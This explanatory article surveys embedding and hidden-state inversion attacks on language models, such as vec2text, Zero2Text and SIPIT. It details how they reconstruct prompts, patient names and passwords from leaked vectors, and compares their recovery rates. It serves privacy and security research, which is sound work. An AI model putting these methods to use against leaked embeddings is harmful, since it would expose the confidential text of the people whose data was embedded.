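# What embedding inversion attacks reveal about how much future text activations could contain

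## Activations, inversion and future text

An embedding inversion attack reconstructs a text from the vectors (long lists of numbers) that a language model computed while reading it. Many companies send such vectors to outside services because search engines can compare them quickly and they look like noise to a person. In his 2024 article in The Gradient, *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, the computer scientist Jack Morris imagined an engineer who may not share customer documents and mistakenly feels safe sending only their vectors. A year earlier, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) had introduced vec2text, an attack that recovers most short passages word for word. Later attacks do much the same to the internal vectors of text-generating models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.

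Inversion attacks recover text the model has already read. Other researchers use vectors from the same kind of model to try to predict what the model is about to write. Whether the success of inversion suggests that they will succeed too depends on some details of how language models work.

### From text to vectors and back to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for newcomers, gives the typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words. The model looks up a fixed starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

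Each layer has two steps. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" differs depending on whether "river" or "money" came before it. A small network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It equals the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far, and whatever a layer adds stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also believe that the stream at one position often reserves space for information about other tokens. Information about earlier text can therefore remain in an activation even if the model has no further use for it.

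The models behind chatbots use causal attention, which means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at "bank" is therefore identical in "the bank of the river" and "the bank of the poor". This makes future text easier to study, because if a hidden state contains information about later words, the model must have inferred it from the text up to that point.

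To generate text, the model turns the final-layer state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token at random from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature (τ) controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants" and 3% to "students", odds of about 2.7 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 7.1 to 1, and at 2 they shrink to 1.6 to 1. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore draw different tokens, and each run's later probabilities depend on the tokens already drawn in that run.

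### What the attacker holds

Researchers use "embedding" for several quite different objects, and Elhage and colleagues note that even residual stream vectors are often called embeddings. A recovery rate means little unless the reader knows which of these objects the attacker started from.

A sentence embedding is a single vector, often of 768 numbers, that represents a whole text. It comes from a separate embedding model, which commonly averages its vectors for the individual tokens and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

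The full set of hidden states at one layer is far bigger because it has one vector per token. In Llama 3 8B, a 1,000-token prompt gives a grid of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about four million numbers. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, point out that each row depends only on its own token and the ones before it. An attacker who knows the first nine tokens therefore only has to work out the tenth from row 10.

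*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) explains the inversion attack using a vocabulary of just a, b and c. The attacker tries each letter as the first token and keeps the one whose hidden state matches the first row of the prompt's hidden states, then tries each letter after it and compares the result with the second row. For a 1,000-token prompt and a vocabulary of 120,000, this takes at most 120 million trials. Guessing the whole prompt at once would mean searching 120,000 to the power of 1,000 candidates.

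A single hidden state is one row of that grid, usually the last. It summarises the entire prompt in 4,096 numbers, and an attacker who has only this row has no earlier rows to check a partial guess against. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this vector is almost always enough to identify the prompt, but they leave to future work an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it.

Future-text experiments tend to start from a single position. In *ParaScopes*, for example, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) try to decode a paragraph from the residual stream at the blank line before it. Near-perfect recovery from a full grid of activations is evidence about a much richer input than these experiments use.

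### Notation

*X* is the text the model has processed so far, *h* is the activation it computes from *X*, and *Y* is the continuation it then generates. For attacks that use a sentence embedding or a full grid of states, *h* is that embedding or grid. Inversion reconstructs *X* from *h*, while future-text decoding predicts *Y* from *h*.

Given the model's weights, *X* completely determines *h*, but it fixes only the probabilities of the continuations that the model could write as *Y*. An inverter therefore has one right answer to find, the text the model has already read, whereas a future-text decoder has to match whichever continuation is sampled. Each token the model writes also becomes part of the text it has read, so an experimenter who saves *h* one token too late gives the decoder information about part of the text it is supposed to predict.

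### Scoring a reconstruction

Suppose the original text is "Please send the signed contract to Maria before Friday" and an attack returns "Please send the signed contract to Martin before Friday". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.

Exact match is the share of texts that an attack reconstructs with every token correct. It gets stricter as texts get longer. If an attack got each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would recover 90% of 10-token texts exactly, 72% of 32-token texts and practically no 1,000-token texts. Real errors are not independent, since one wrong token can cause errors in the ones after it. Even so, an exact-match figure is close to useless without the text length.

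Token F1 measures the overlap between the recovered and the true tokens on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight of the nine recovered words occur in the original (precision), and eight of the nine original words occur in the reconstruction (recall). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 88.9 here. It ignores word order, so the nine original words in reverse order would score 100.

BLEU, which IBM researchers invented to grade machine translation, does take order into account. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe the recipe. Count how many of the reconstruction's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the original, allowing each no more matches than the original has copies of it. Here the counts are 8 of 9, 6 of 8, 4 of 7 and 3 of 6. Then take the geometric mean:

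BLEU = 100 × (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4) ≈ 66

A reconstruction shorter than the original also gets a penalty, which does not apply here because both have nine words. The one wrong name lowers the score by a third because every run of words that includes it fails to match the original. The backwards version would score 0.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A crude version, which can be calculated by hand, represents each sentence by its word counts. If two sentences each have nine different words and share eight of them, each vector has nine ones, and the cosine is 8 / (√9 × √9), or about 0.89.

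Researchers compare texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors from a trained embedding model, but this measure can give high scores to quite poor reconstructions. In one test by Morris and colleagues, a first-guess model reached a cosine of 0.91 with a token F1 of 67, a BLEU of 32 and no exact matches. An attacker can still use cosine similarity to guide the reconstruction, because it requires only the stolen vector and not the secret text. Researchers studying future text use it because two continuations can express the same content in different words.

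None of these scores reflects which word is wrong. In the example, the wrong word is the name, arguably the word an attacker wants most. Vec2text made this kind of mistake with a hospital note about an invented patient called Rhona Arntson, producing "Rhona Arpson" from the note's vector.

### Access to the model

An attacker with white-box access has the target model's weights and can run the model on any text, inspect every layer and compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. Słowikowski and Majewski's attack needs all of this. It puts an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token, uses gradients to adjust the vector until the model's hidden state matches the leaked one, and then searches the real tokens nearest to the result.

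An attacker with black-box access can only observe the model's vectors or query the model. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an outside auditor who receives hidden states to check a model's behaviour. The auditor can submit their own texts, collect the resulting hidden states, and train a second model to translate states into text. How well this works depends partly on how closely the auditor's texts resemble the victim's. Researchers who study future text mostly run open models on their own machines, so they already have white-box access and can't fix a failing decoder by getting better access.

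### Four meanings of "contain"

This section examines the inference that if a vector holds a paragraph the model has already read, it may also hold one the model has not yet written.

There is some reason to think that activations contain information about future text. Models choose one token at a time yet produce coherent text over many paragraphs, and Pochinkov and colleagues argue that staying on topic requires some representation of upcoming content. They propose a testable definition: a model plans a paragraph if information about that paragraph can be decoded from its activations beforehand. They also name two weaknesses of this definition. A powerful enough decoder may infer a plan that isn't there from correlations between earlier and later text, and a failure to decode anything may only mean that the decoder is bad.

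Much of the difficulty sits in the words "hold" and "contain", which can mean at least four things:

- There is room for it: the vector has enough numbers, at enough precision, for some code to store the text in it.
- It could be worked out in principle: someone with unlimited computing power could derive the text, or the probability of the text, from the vector.
- A given decoder can read it: a specified method predicts the text better with the vector than without it.
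- The model uses it: the information in the vector affects what the model goes on to write.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) gives the capacity of a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each as 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. A vector of random numbers has the same capacity, so this figure doesn't show how much text an activation contains.

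Saying that *h* contains future text in principle is a weaker claim than it sounds. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the map from *X* to *h* is almost surely injective, meaning that two different texts never produce the same vector. So *h* identifies *X*, and *X* together with the model's weights determines the probability of every possible *Y*. In this sense *h* already contains everything that anyone could know about the continuation before its tokens are sampled. This would be true even of a model that never prepared anything beyond the next token.

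Experiments are needed to determine how much information a given decoder can read, a quantity theorists call usable information. Inversion attacks provide a great deal of this evidence, but only about *X*. They also don't test whether the model uses what the attacker recovers. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) is named for the difference between storing information and using it, which it tests causally in small transformers that work with digits and number bases.

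Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of that gap for future text in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four open models write 2,000 stories and trained linear decoders to predict the types of upcoming events from the hidden states at the end of each story event. In every model, the decoders beat the base rates for at least four events ahead, but their advantage over predictors given only the text so far was limited to the next event.

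The team then had two of the models, OLMo and Gemma, write new stories while it pushed their hidden states along the direction the decoder associated with social events, such as a change in a relationship. A strong enough push raised or lowered the share of social events in OLMo's stories as intended. Gemma's stories showed no comparable response under the settings the team tried, although Gemma's upcoming events had been just as easy to decode.

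## Recovering a text from its sentence embedding

An attacker who hacks into a vector database, one of the scenarios in The Gradient, gets sentence embeddings but no text. GTR-base, an open text-search model, turns anything from a five-word question to a whole paragraph into 768 numbers, so the attacker can't work through the text one token at a time, as they could with the hidden states for every token.

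The attacker can usually run the encoder, the model that produced the vectors, because so many companies rely on the same few. Morris and colleagues therefore treated inversion as a search. If φ is the encoder and *h* the stolen vector, the attacker wants the text whose own embedding lies closest to *h*:

X̂ = argmax over all texts x of cos(φ(x), h)

If the embedding of a guess has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target embedding, the guess is almost certainly the original text. An attacker cannot try every possible text, but vec2text can find the right one in a few thousand tries.

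### How vec2text works

Earlier attacks tried to recover the text from its embedding in a single pass. Li, Xu and Song's Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA), from 2023, gives the embedding to a text generator as its first input. GEIA trains this generator to write out the original sentence one token at a time, according to *ctELM* (2026). Morris and colleagues tested a decoder of this kind on 32-token Wikipedia passages. It got a token F1 of 47 and a BLEU of 1.0, so it recovered a fair number of the original words but almost no phrases.

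Vec2text also begins with a single pass, in which a model makes a first guess at the text. Morris and colleagues trained this model on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens, and their GTR-base embeddings. They started from T5-base, an open Google model that takes one sequence as input and outputs another. T5 takes one vector per token, so a small added network converts the embedding into 16 vectors to use in place of token vectors.

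The attack then embeds its guess with the target encoder. A second model, the corrector, receives the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the guess's tokens, and writes a new version of the whole text. Its input is 80 vectors long, with 16 for each of the three embeddings and 32 for the tokens. The team trained the corrector to turn the first model's guesses for the training passages into the true passages in a single correction, but during an attack it runs repeatedly on its own output.

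One of the test inputs was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had his name right but had him born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974 and called him simply an artist. Its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second version fixed the year and the profession but gave the birthplace as "Egeland", and the third had every fact right but lacked one comma. Both scored 0.99. The fourth matched the original. A text that scores 0.99 can therefore still have fairly important details wrong.

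A single chain of corrections can get stuck, so the full attack follows several at once using beam search. With a beam width of 8, it keeps eight versions of the text, writes eight corrections of each, embeds all 64 and selects the eight whose embeddings are closest to the target. Fifty rounds take up to 3,200 queries for one text. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, counted 3,144 on average when they ran vec2text with these settings.

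On the Wikipedia passages, the first guess scored 31.9 BLEU. One correction raised this to 50.7, and fifty raised it to 85.4, with 40.6% of the texts recovered exactly. Adding beam search raised BLEU to 97.3 and exact matches to 92.0%. Exact matches more than doubled because most of the remaining errors were small. Token F1 was already 97 before beam search, or roughly one wrong token in a 32-token text.

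### The part played by feedback

Morris and colleagues also trained a corrector that was not given the embedding of its own guess. After 50 rounds without beam search, the normal corrector recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, while the one without this feedback recovered 4.2%. The 52.0% is higher than the 40.6% in their main results, which also come from 50 rounds without beam search, but the effect of feedback is several times larger than that discrepancy.

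The quality of the first guess hardly matters. Twenty rounds of correction produced 50.0% exact matches when they started from random tokens and 51.6% when they started from the trained model's guess. Nearly everything the attack recovers must therefore come from comparing guesses with the stolen vector.

A researcher who tries to predict upcoming text from an activation can't correct guesses this way. The activation *h* is the same whatever continuation *Y* follows, so a wrong guess at *Y* produces no mismatch to correct.

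### Longer and unfamiliar texts

Morris and colleagues also attacked text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial encoder from OpenAI, using passages from the web collection MS MARCO. A version of vec2text trained on passages of up to 32 tokens recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts exactly. Another version, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, exactly recovered only 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens, although its token F1 was still 84.

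The researchers then tested vec2text on texts from BEIR, a set of benchmarks for search engines. It recovered 66% of Quora questions exactly, with a BLEU of 95.5; these were about 16 tokens long. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, BLEU was 14.5. Between those lengths, BLEU mostly fell as texts got longer, but the datasets also differ in subject and style. MS MARCO and Climate-FEVER have nearly the same average length, about 73 tokens, but BLEU was 59.6 on MS MARCO, which vec2text had trained on, and 44.9 on Climate-FEVER, which it had not seen.

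Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated these experiments with the models Morris and colleagues had released. They got 58.1 and 54.8 for the same two datasets, so the attack's performance may drop less on unfamiliar text than the original figures suggest. On several other datasets, their scores were well below the originals. They suspect the original team used unpublished model versions, and they found that some of the original samples had as few as 90 texts.

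Seputis and colleagues reproduced the main result, recovering 94.0% of 32-token texts exactly on GTR-base, slightly more than the original 92.0%. For OpenAI's encoder, only the 128-token version of the attack was public. It recovered 8.1% of 81-token texts exactly, matching the original result, but only 4.8% of 32-token texts, compared with 60.9% for the unreleased version. Shorter texts should be easier to recover, but both released models did best at the length they were trained on, so part of the apparent effect of length comes from the attack's training.

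### Names and passwords

Morris and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real privacy breach, using hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database. The public release has no patient names, so they used a version to which other researchers had added invented ones. They cut the notes to 32 tokens and kept those with at least one name. Vec2text recovered 26.0% of the notes word for word from their GTR-base embeddings, but it recovered the full name in 89.2% of cases, up from 10.8% for its first guess alone.

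The attack was most accurate on generic words such as "arrived" and least accurate on specialised terms such as "hypoxic" and multi-word entries such as the time at which a ventilator was stopped. More generally, vec2text does better on words that were common in its training data, though it also recovers some words that were absent from it. Morris and colleagues think it assembles these from familiar tokens.

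Seputis and colleagues also tried the attack on passwords without any surrounding text, unlike names in a sentence. They took 1,000 from each of three strength levels in a 2015 leak at the web host 000webhost. The released model for OpenAI's encoder, which wasn't trained on passwords, recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The easy passwords were often a name and a couple of digits. The released model for GTR-base recovered none at any level, even though its token F1 on easy passwords was about the same. The two tests differ in both the encoder and the attack's training data, so we can't tell from them which caused the gap. Seputis and colleagues suggest it was the smaller training set used for the GTR-base model.

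### Attacks with less data or fewer queries

Vec2text requires millions of texts with their embeddings, a new pair of models for every encoder, and thousands of queries for each text it reconstructs. Several later attacks avoid one or more of these requirements. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), which compares them, finds that they all still require either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts and their embeddings, so none works from a stolen vector alone.

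*ALGEN* (2025) needs very few leaked pairs of text and embedding. The attacker trains a decoder for their own encoder, then uses the leaked pairs to fit a linear map from the victim's vectors to the attacker's. A single pair gave a ROUGE-L of 10. ROUGE-L scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. With more pairs, the score rose above 41 on two OpenAI encoders. The decoder reaches only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, which need no mapping, so a better decoder might recover more from the same vectors.

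Zero-shot attacks, which appeared in 2025, train nothing for the target encoder. They use an ordinary language model to write candidate texts and steer it towards the stolen vector, and they tend to recover a text's meaning better than its wording. Zero2Text, which Kim and colleagues published in February 2026, works this way. It builds a text one token at a time:

1. A small open language model, Qwen3-0.6B, proposes up to 1,000 next tokens, filtered so that they aren't all near-synonyms.
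2. An encoder on the attacker's machine embeds the resulting candidates, and a linear map converts these vectors into estimates of the ones the victim's encoder would produce.
3. The attack sends only the most promising candidates to the real encoder and refits the map with the answers.
4. It scores every candidate on how natural the text is and how close its estimated vector lies to the target, and keeps the best ten.

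The second part of the score counts for more as the map becomes more accurate. The attack refits the map for each stolen vector, so it doesn't depend on training texts that resemble the victim's.

Zero2Text reached a BLEU-2 of 17.1 on 200 MS MARCO texts embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, using about 2,180 queries per text. BLEU-2 is a more lenient version of BLEU that counts only matching words and word pairs. The score rose to 20.9 with a stronger encoder on the attacker's side. In one example, an eavesdropper would learn the topic and the key name from the reconstruction. The original text described BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation and air conditioning. The reconstruction named BACnet and correctly described its use in building automation, but in different sentences and without mentioning air conditioning.

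Kim and colleagues compared this with a vec2text model they trained on only 1,000 texts from a different collection. It scored a BLEU-2 of 2.6 and produced mostly gibberish on GTR-base, the encoder on which the original vec2text had recovered 92% of texts exactly. The corrector had too little training data to use the feedback. *ALGEN* also did worse when its 1,000 pairs came from a different kind of text, with a ROUGE-L of about 14 on text-embedding-3-small.

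Also in February 2026, *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) introduced an attack that recovers text without querying the encoder during the attack. Its masked diffusion model starts with 32 blanks and fills them in over several passes, each of which can use the words already in place on either side. The stolen vector adjusts the scale and offset of the values in every layer of the model. Xiao notes that the attacker still has to query the encoder beforehand to make training data, in this case two million texts for each encoder.

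Xiao reports a headline token accuracy of 81.3% on an encoder called Qwen3-Embedding, but the best exact-match rate for whole texts was only 13.1%. In a separate test, the attack reconstructed one sentence in ten languages, and for the same encoder the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.585 with their targets. The attack never embeds its own guesses, so it lacks the feedback vec2text relied on for most of its exact matches.

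Two more attacks followed later in 2026. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) targets embeddings with random noise added as a defence. In November, Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained vec2text for text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and GTR-base, using 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and about 770 GPU-hours. They then ran a reduced version of the attack, with at most five corrections and no beam search. Their test texts were all 60 to 80 characters long, or very roughly 15 to 20 tokens of English prose.

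The OpenAI encoder gave the highest exact-match rates, from 9.8% on code snippets to 47.4% on health-related prompts. The rates ran from 7.0% to 31.6% for mistral-embed and from 6.0% to 14.8% for GTR-base. Elaasar and Lopes also had a language model reword each of their general prompts. Exact match on the OpenAI encoder fell from 24.5% for the originals to 19.8% for the paraphrases, and it fell similarly on the other two encoders. Phrasing therefore affects how easily the attack recovers a sentence, even when the meaning stays much the same.

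### Comparing the recovery rates

The table lists the main results. "Queries" means that the attacker sends guesses to the target encoder during the attack.

| Attack and source | Target encoder | Access and training data | Text length | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Queries; 5 million Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | Exact match | 92.0% |
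| Vec2text, Morris and colleagues | text-embedding-ada-002 | Queries; MS MARCO passages of up to 32 tokens | 32 tokens | Exact match | 60.9% |
| Vec2text, Morris and colleagues | text-embedding-ada-002 | Queries; MS MARCO passages of up to 128 tokens | 81 tokens | Exact match | 8.0% |
| Vec2text, Seputis and colleagues | GTR-base | Queries; released 32-token model | 32 tokens | Exact match | 94.0% |
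| Vec2text, Seputis and colleagues | text-embedding-ada-002 | Queries; released 128-token model | 32 tokens | Exact match | 4.8% |
| Vec2text on passwords, Seputis and colleagues | text-embedding-ada-002 | Queries; released 128-token model | 3.5 (easy) to 11.2 (hard) tokens on average | Exact match | 36% (easy) to 4% (hard) |
| Zero2Text, Kim and colleagues | text-embedding-3-small | Queries; no training data | Up to 32 tokens | BLEU-2 | 17.1 |
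| Vec2text, Kim and colleagues | GTR-base | Queries; 1,000 texts from another collection | Up to 32 tokens | BLEU-2 | 2.6 |
| Masked diffusion, Xiao | Three open encoders | No queries; 2 million texts per encoder | 32 tokens | Exact match | 13.1% at best |
| Vec2text, Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | Queries; 8.8 million MS MARCO passages | 60–80 characters | Exact match, ignoring case | 9.8% to 47.4% by type of text |
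| Vec2text, Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | Queries; 8.8 million MS MARCO passages | 60–80 characters | Exact match, ignoring case | 6.0% to 14.8% by type of text |

Most pairs of rows can't be compared fairly. Zero2Text's 17.1 and the original vec2text's 92.0% come from different encoders and different metrics, one of which gives credit for partial matches. Kim and colleagues report BLEU-2 scores up to 6.4 times those of vec2text against one OpenAI encoder, but this assumes an attacker with only 1,000 training texts. An attacker with five million would do better with vec2text, at least on texts similar to the training texts.

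Vec2text recovered 92.0% of texts from GTR-base embeddings in 2023, while Elaasar and Lopes recovered at most 14.8% in 2026. This doesn't mean embeddings became safer, because both attacks used the same encoder. Elaasar and Lopes searched far less at the end and trained for only two passes over their data, while Morris and colleagues trained vec2text for a hundred. Elaasar and Lopes say their figures are not an upper limit.

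Their results are also not enough to rank the encoders. The vectors from text-embedding-3-small have 1,536 numbers, twice as many as those from GTR-base, but size alone may not explain the higher rates, because the encoders were also trained differently and each attack comes from a single training run. On the paraphrased prompts, reconstructions from GTR-base had a BLEU of 24.4, compared with 13.8 for mistral-embed, even though GTR-base's vectors are smaller (768 numbers against 1,024).

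The most useful comparison is between the two rows for text-embedding-ada-002 at 32 tokens, which use the same encoder, text collection and length and differ only in the trained attack. One attack recovers 60.9% of texts exactly and the other 4.8%. Anyone who had tried only the weaker attack might have concluded that the embeddings don't contain the wording of the texts. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect the attack, the encoder or the kind of text.

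High recovery rates can also mislead, because a decoder trained on ordinary language can fill in predictable words without using the embedding. Xiao checked for this with a language model that generated text without access to the embedding, and it got 2.1% of tokens right. Elaasar and Lopes ran no such baseline, and they suspect that stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" made the health prompts easier to recover. Recovered birth dates and passwords are better evidence that the information came from the embedding, since training on ordinary English does little to help a decoder guess digits.

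When an attack recovers the wrong text, embedding that text and comparing it with the stolen vector often shows that the vector held information the attack didn't use. Zero2Text's reconstructions from text-embedding-3-small had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the target embeddings, while the original texts would score 1. The stolen vector was therefore enough to rule out the typical reconstruction, but the search hadn't found a better one.

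One way to show that a detail is missing from an embedding would be to find two texts that differ in that detail but have the same vector. Earlier researchers had constructed pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common, and Morris and colleagues accept that some embeddings may be impossible to invert. But they found no sign that such collisions interfered with inversion in their own experiments.

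## Recovering a prompt from hidden states, by layer and model size

In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved an injectivity theorem showing that two different texts almost never produce the same hidden-state vector in text-generating models. They also recovered short prompts without error. Other attacks on hidden states do much worse, especially at deeper layers, which might suggest that models lose the wording of a prompt as they process it.

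### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Under the theorem's assumptions, the probability that any two different prompts produce the same final-layer state at their last position is zero. The model must have causal attention, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It must also be a real-analytic function of its weights, a strong form of smoothness that common designs satisfy. The weights must start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and then be trained with any finite number of gradient descent steps, each of which shifts them in the direction that reduces the model's error.

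The proof starts with a pair of prompts. Let *f*(θ) be the squared distance between their states in a model with weights θ. The prompts collide when *f*(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set is like a curve on a sheet of paper, which covers no area, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it.

One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states is therefore enough. If their last tokens differ, one can switch off the rest of the network and give those tokens different starting vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, one can set an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions) to copy the first differing token into the last position. So *f* isn't zero everywhere, and random starting weights separate the pair with probability one. Because the number of possible prompts is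 finite, random starting weights also separate all pairs at once with probability one.

Training could undo this if it moved a whole region of possible weights into the measure-zero set where different prompts produce the same hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient descent step can stretch and bend such a region but can't flatten it, except at a set of weights that also has measure zero. An engineer could still create a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

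von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to the other layers. The same paper lists common training practices that the theory doesn't cover, such as clipping large gradients and updating weights at low precision. The theorem is therefore about an idealised model, and evidence about real ones has to come from experiments.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through several models and compared the last-token states of about five billion pairs. No pair was less than 0.000001 apart, their threshold for a collision. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. In a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with weights rounded to 4 bits, the corresponding distances were 0.005, 0.465 and 3.975.

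They then searched where collisions seemed most likely, by taking the ten prompts with the most similar states, adding every token in the vocabulary to the end of each, and comparing all the results. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Google's Gemma 3 1B, after comparing more than 343 billion pairs for each model.

Von Strauss found that distances between prompts also grow at deeper layers in other Llama and Qwen models, and traced the increase to the vectors getting longer. After a correction for length, the separation between prompts stayed about the same across layers and model sizes, so the growing distances don't necessarily mean that prompts become easier to tell apart at deeper layers.

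### Finding the prompt one token at a time

SIPIT, the attack Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, works through the states of one layer in order, as in the earlier example with the letters a, b and c. Suppose each state in that example is a pair of numbers, and the attacker has two leaked states, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.7).

| Prompt the attacker tries | State at its last position | Leaked state to match |
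|---|---|---|
| a | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2): match |
| b | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| c | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| aa | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.7) |
| ab | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.7): match |
| ac | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.7) |

The first token must be "a" and the second "b". The state for "b" is (0.1, 0.8) when "b" comes first but (0.4, 0.7) when it follows "a", so the attacker has to recover the tokens from left to right.

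With a real vocabulary, SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. Like Słowikowski and Majewski's attack, it adjusts a vector in place of the unknown token, but after every adjustment it tests the nearest real token it hasn't already ruled out. Errors in the leaked states don't matter if they are smaller than half the distance between the hidden states of the two closest candidates.

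Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 10 of them made of random tokens. It recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took about 65 minutes per prompt. HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to find prompts, took even longer and recovered none.

The team also ran SIPIT on 4-bit versions of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 prompts of only 10 tokens each. It again recovered every token. On average it tested about 60 of the 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary at each position, and about 270 of the 128,000 in Llama's. Recovering a prompt took just under two minutes for Mistral and about nine for Llama.

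In a separate timing test with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SIPIT took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first. Each trial at a deeper layer requires running more of the model, but Nikolaou and colleagues think the deeper states may reduce the number of trials.

### Solving for all the tokens at once

In July 2025, Dong and colleagues introduced two white-box attacks that work on all positions in the prompt together. The first, Embedding Recovery, puts an adjustable vector at each position. It runs these vectors through the model up to the layer of the leaked states, compares the results with those states, and uses gradients to adjust the vectors. After thousands of steps, it replaces each vector with the token whose input embedding is most similar.

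This works well at shallow layers but becomes unstable deeper in the model, because the gradient passes back through every layer and each can make it larger. At layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model with 32 layers, gradients reached about 10¹². The second attack, Token Basis Selection, avoids this instability by building each adjustable vector as a weighted mixture of 4,096 fixed directions derived from the model's table of starting vectors. It adjusts only the mixture weights, and a bounding function keeps the vectors from growing too large.

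Dong and colleagues tested both attacks on 479 instructions of up to 63 tokens each. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Layer (of 32) | Attack | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4% | 75.3 |
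| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4.0% | 56.0 |

At layer 8, Embedding Recovery recovered more of the tokens but rarely got a whole prompt right. It tended to insert stray tokens, in one case turning the date "2/2/2017" into "två017". At layer 16 it barely worked, with a token F1 of 7.6 on a sample of 200 prompts.

To test longer texts, the team used the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections of medical, counselling and coding questions. Token Basis Selection reconstructed the longest, a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with a token F1 of 86.9. With the best settings, average F1 was above 96 on the medical and counselling prompts and above 92 on the coding prompts.

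The attack didn't recover any of these long prompts exactly from Llama 3. In a 384-token message to a counsellor, for example, it produced "boyfriend" where the original had "friend". The correct token was the third closest to the vector the attack had found. Running the model on the three candidates could have revealed the right one, but the attack doesn't include this check.

Dong and colleagues trained T5-base for a black-box attack that translates the middle-layer states of Llama 3.1 8B back into text. The model exactly recovered 61.4% of instructions from the same collection as its training data, which averaged 26 tokens, with a token F1 of 96.9. It recovered no prompts exactly from a different collection, where they averaged 177 tokens, and F1 fell to 72.9.

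The white-box attacks insert stray tokens, sometimes in Russian or Korean, while the trained inverter writes fluent text but may leave out whole sentences. When trained on general requests, the inverter couldn't meaningfully reconstruct long coding prompts.

### Lost information or a harder search?

The best exact-match rate fell from 52.6% at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B to 4.0% at layer 32. Dong and colleagues think this is partly because deeper states contain fewer features of the input text, but their results suggest that most of the fall comes from the difficulty of the search.

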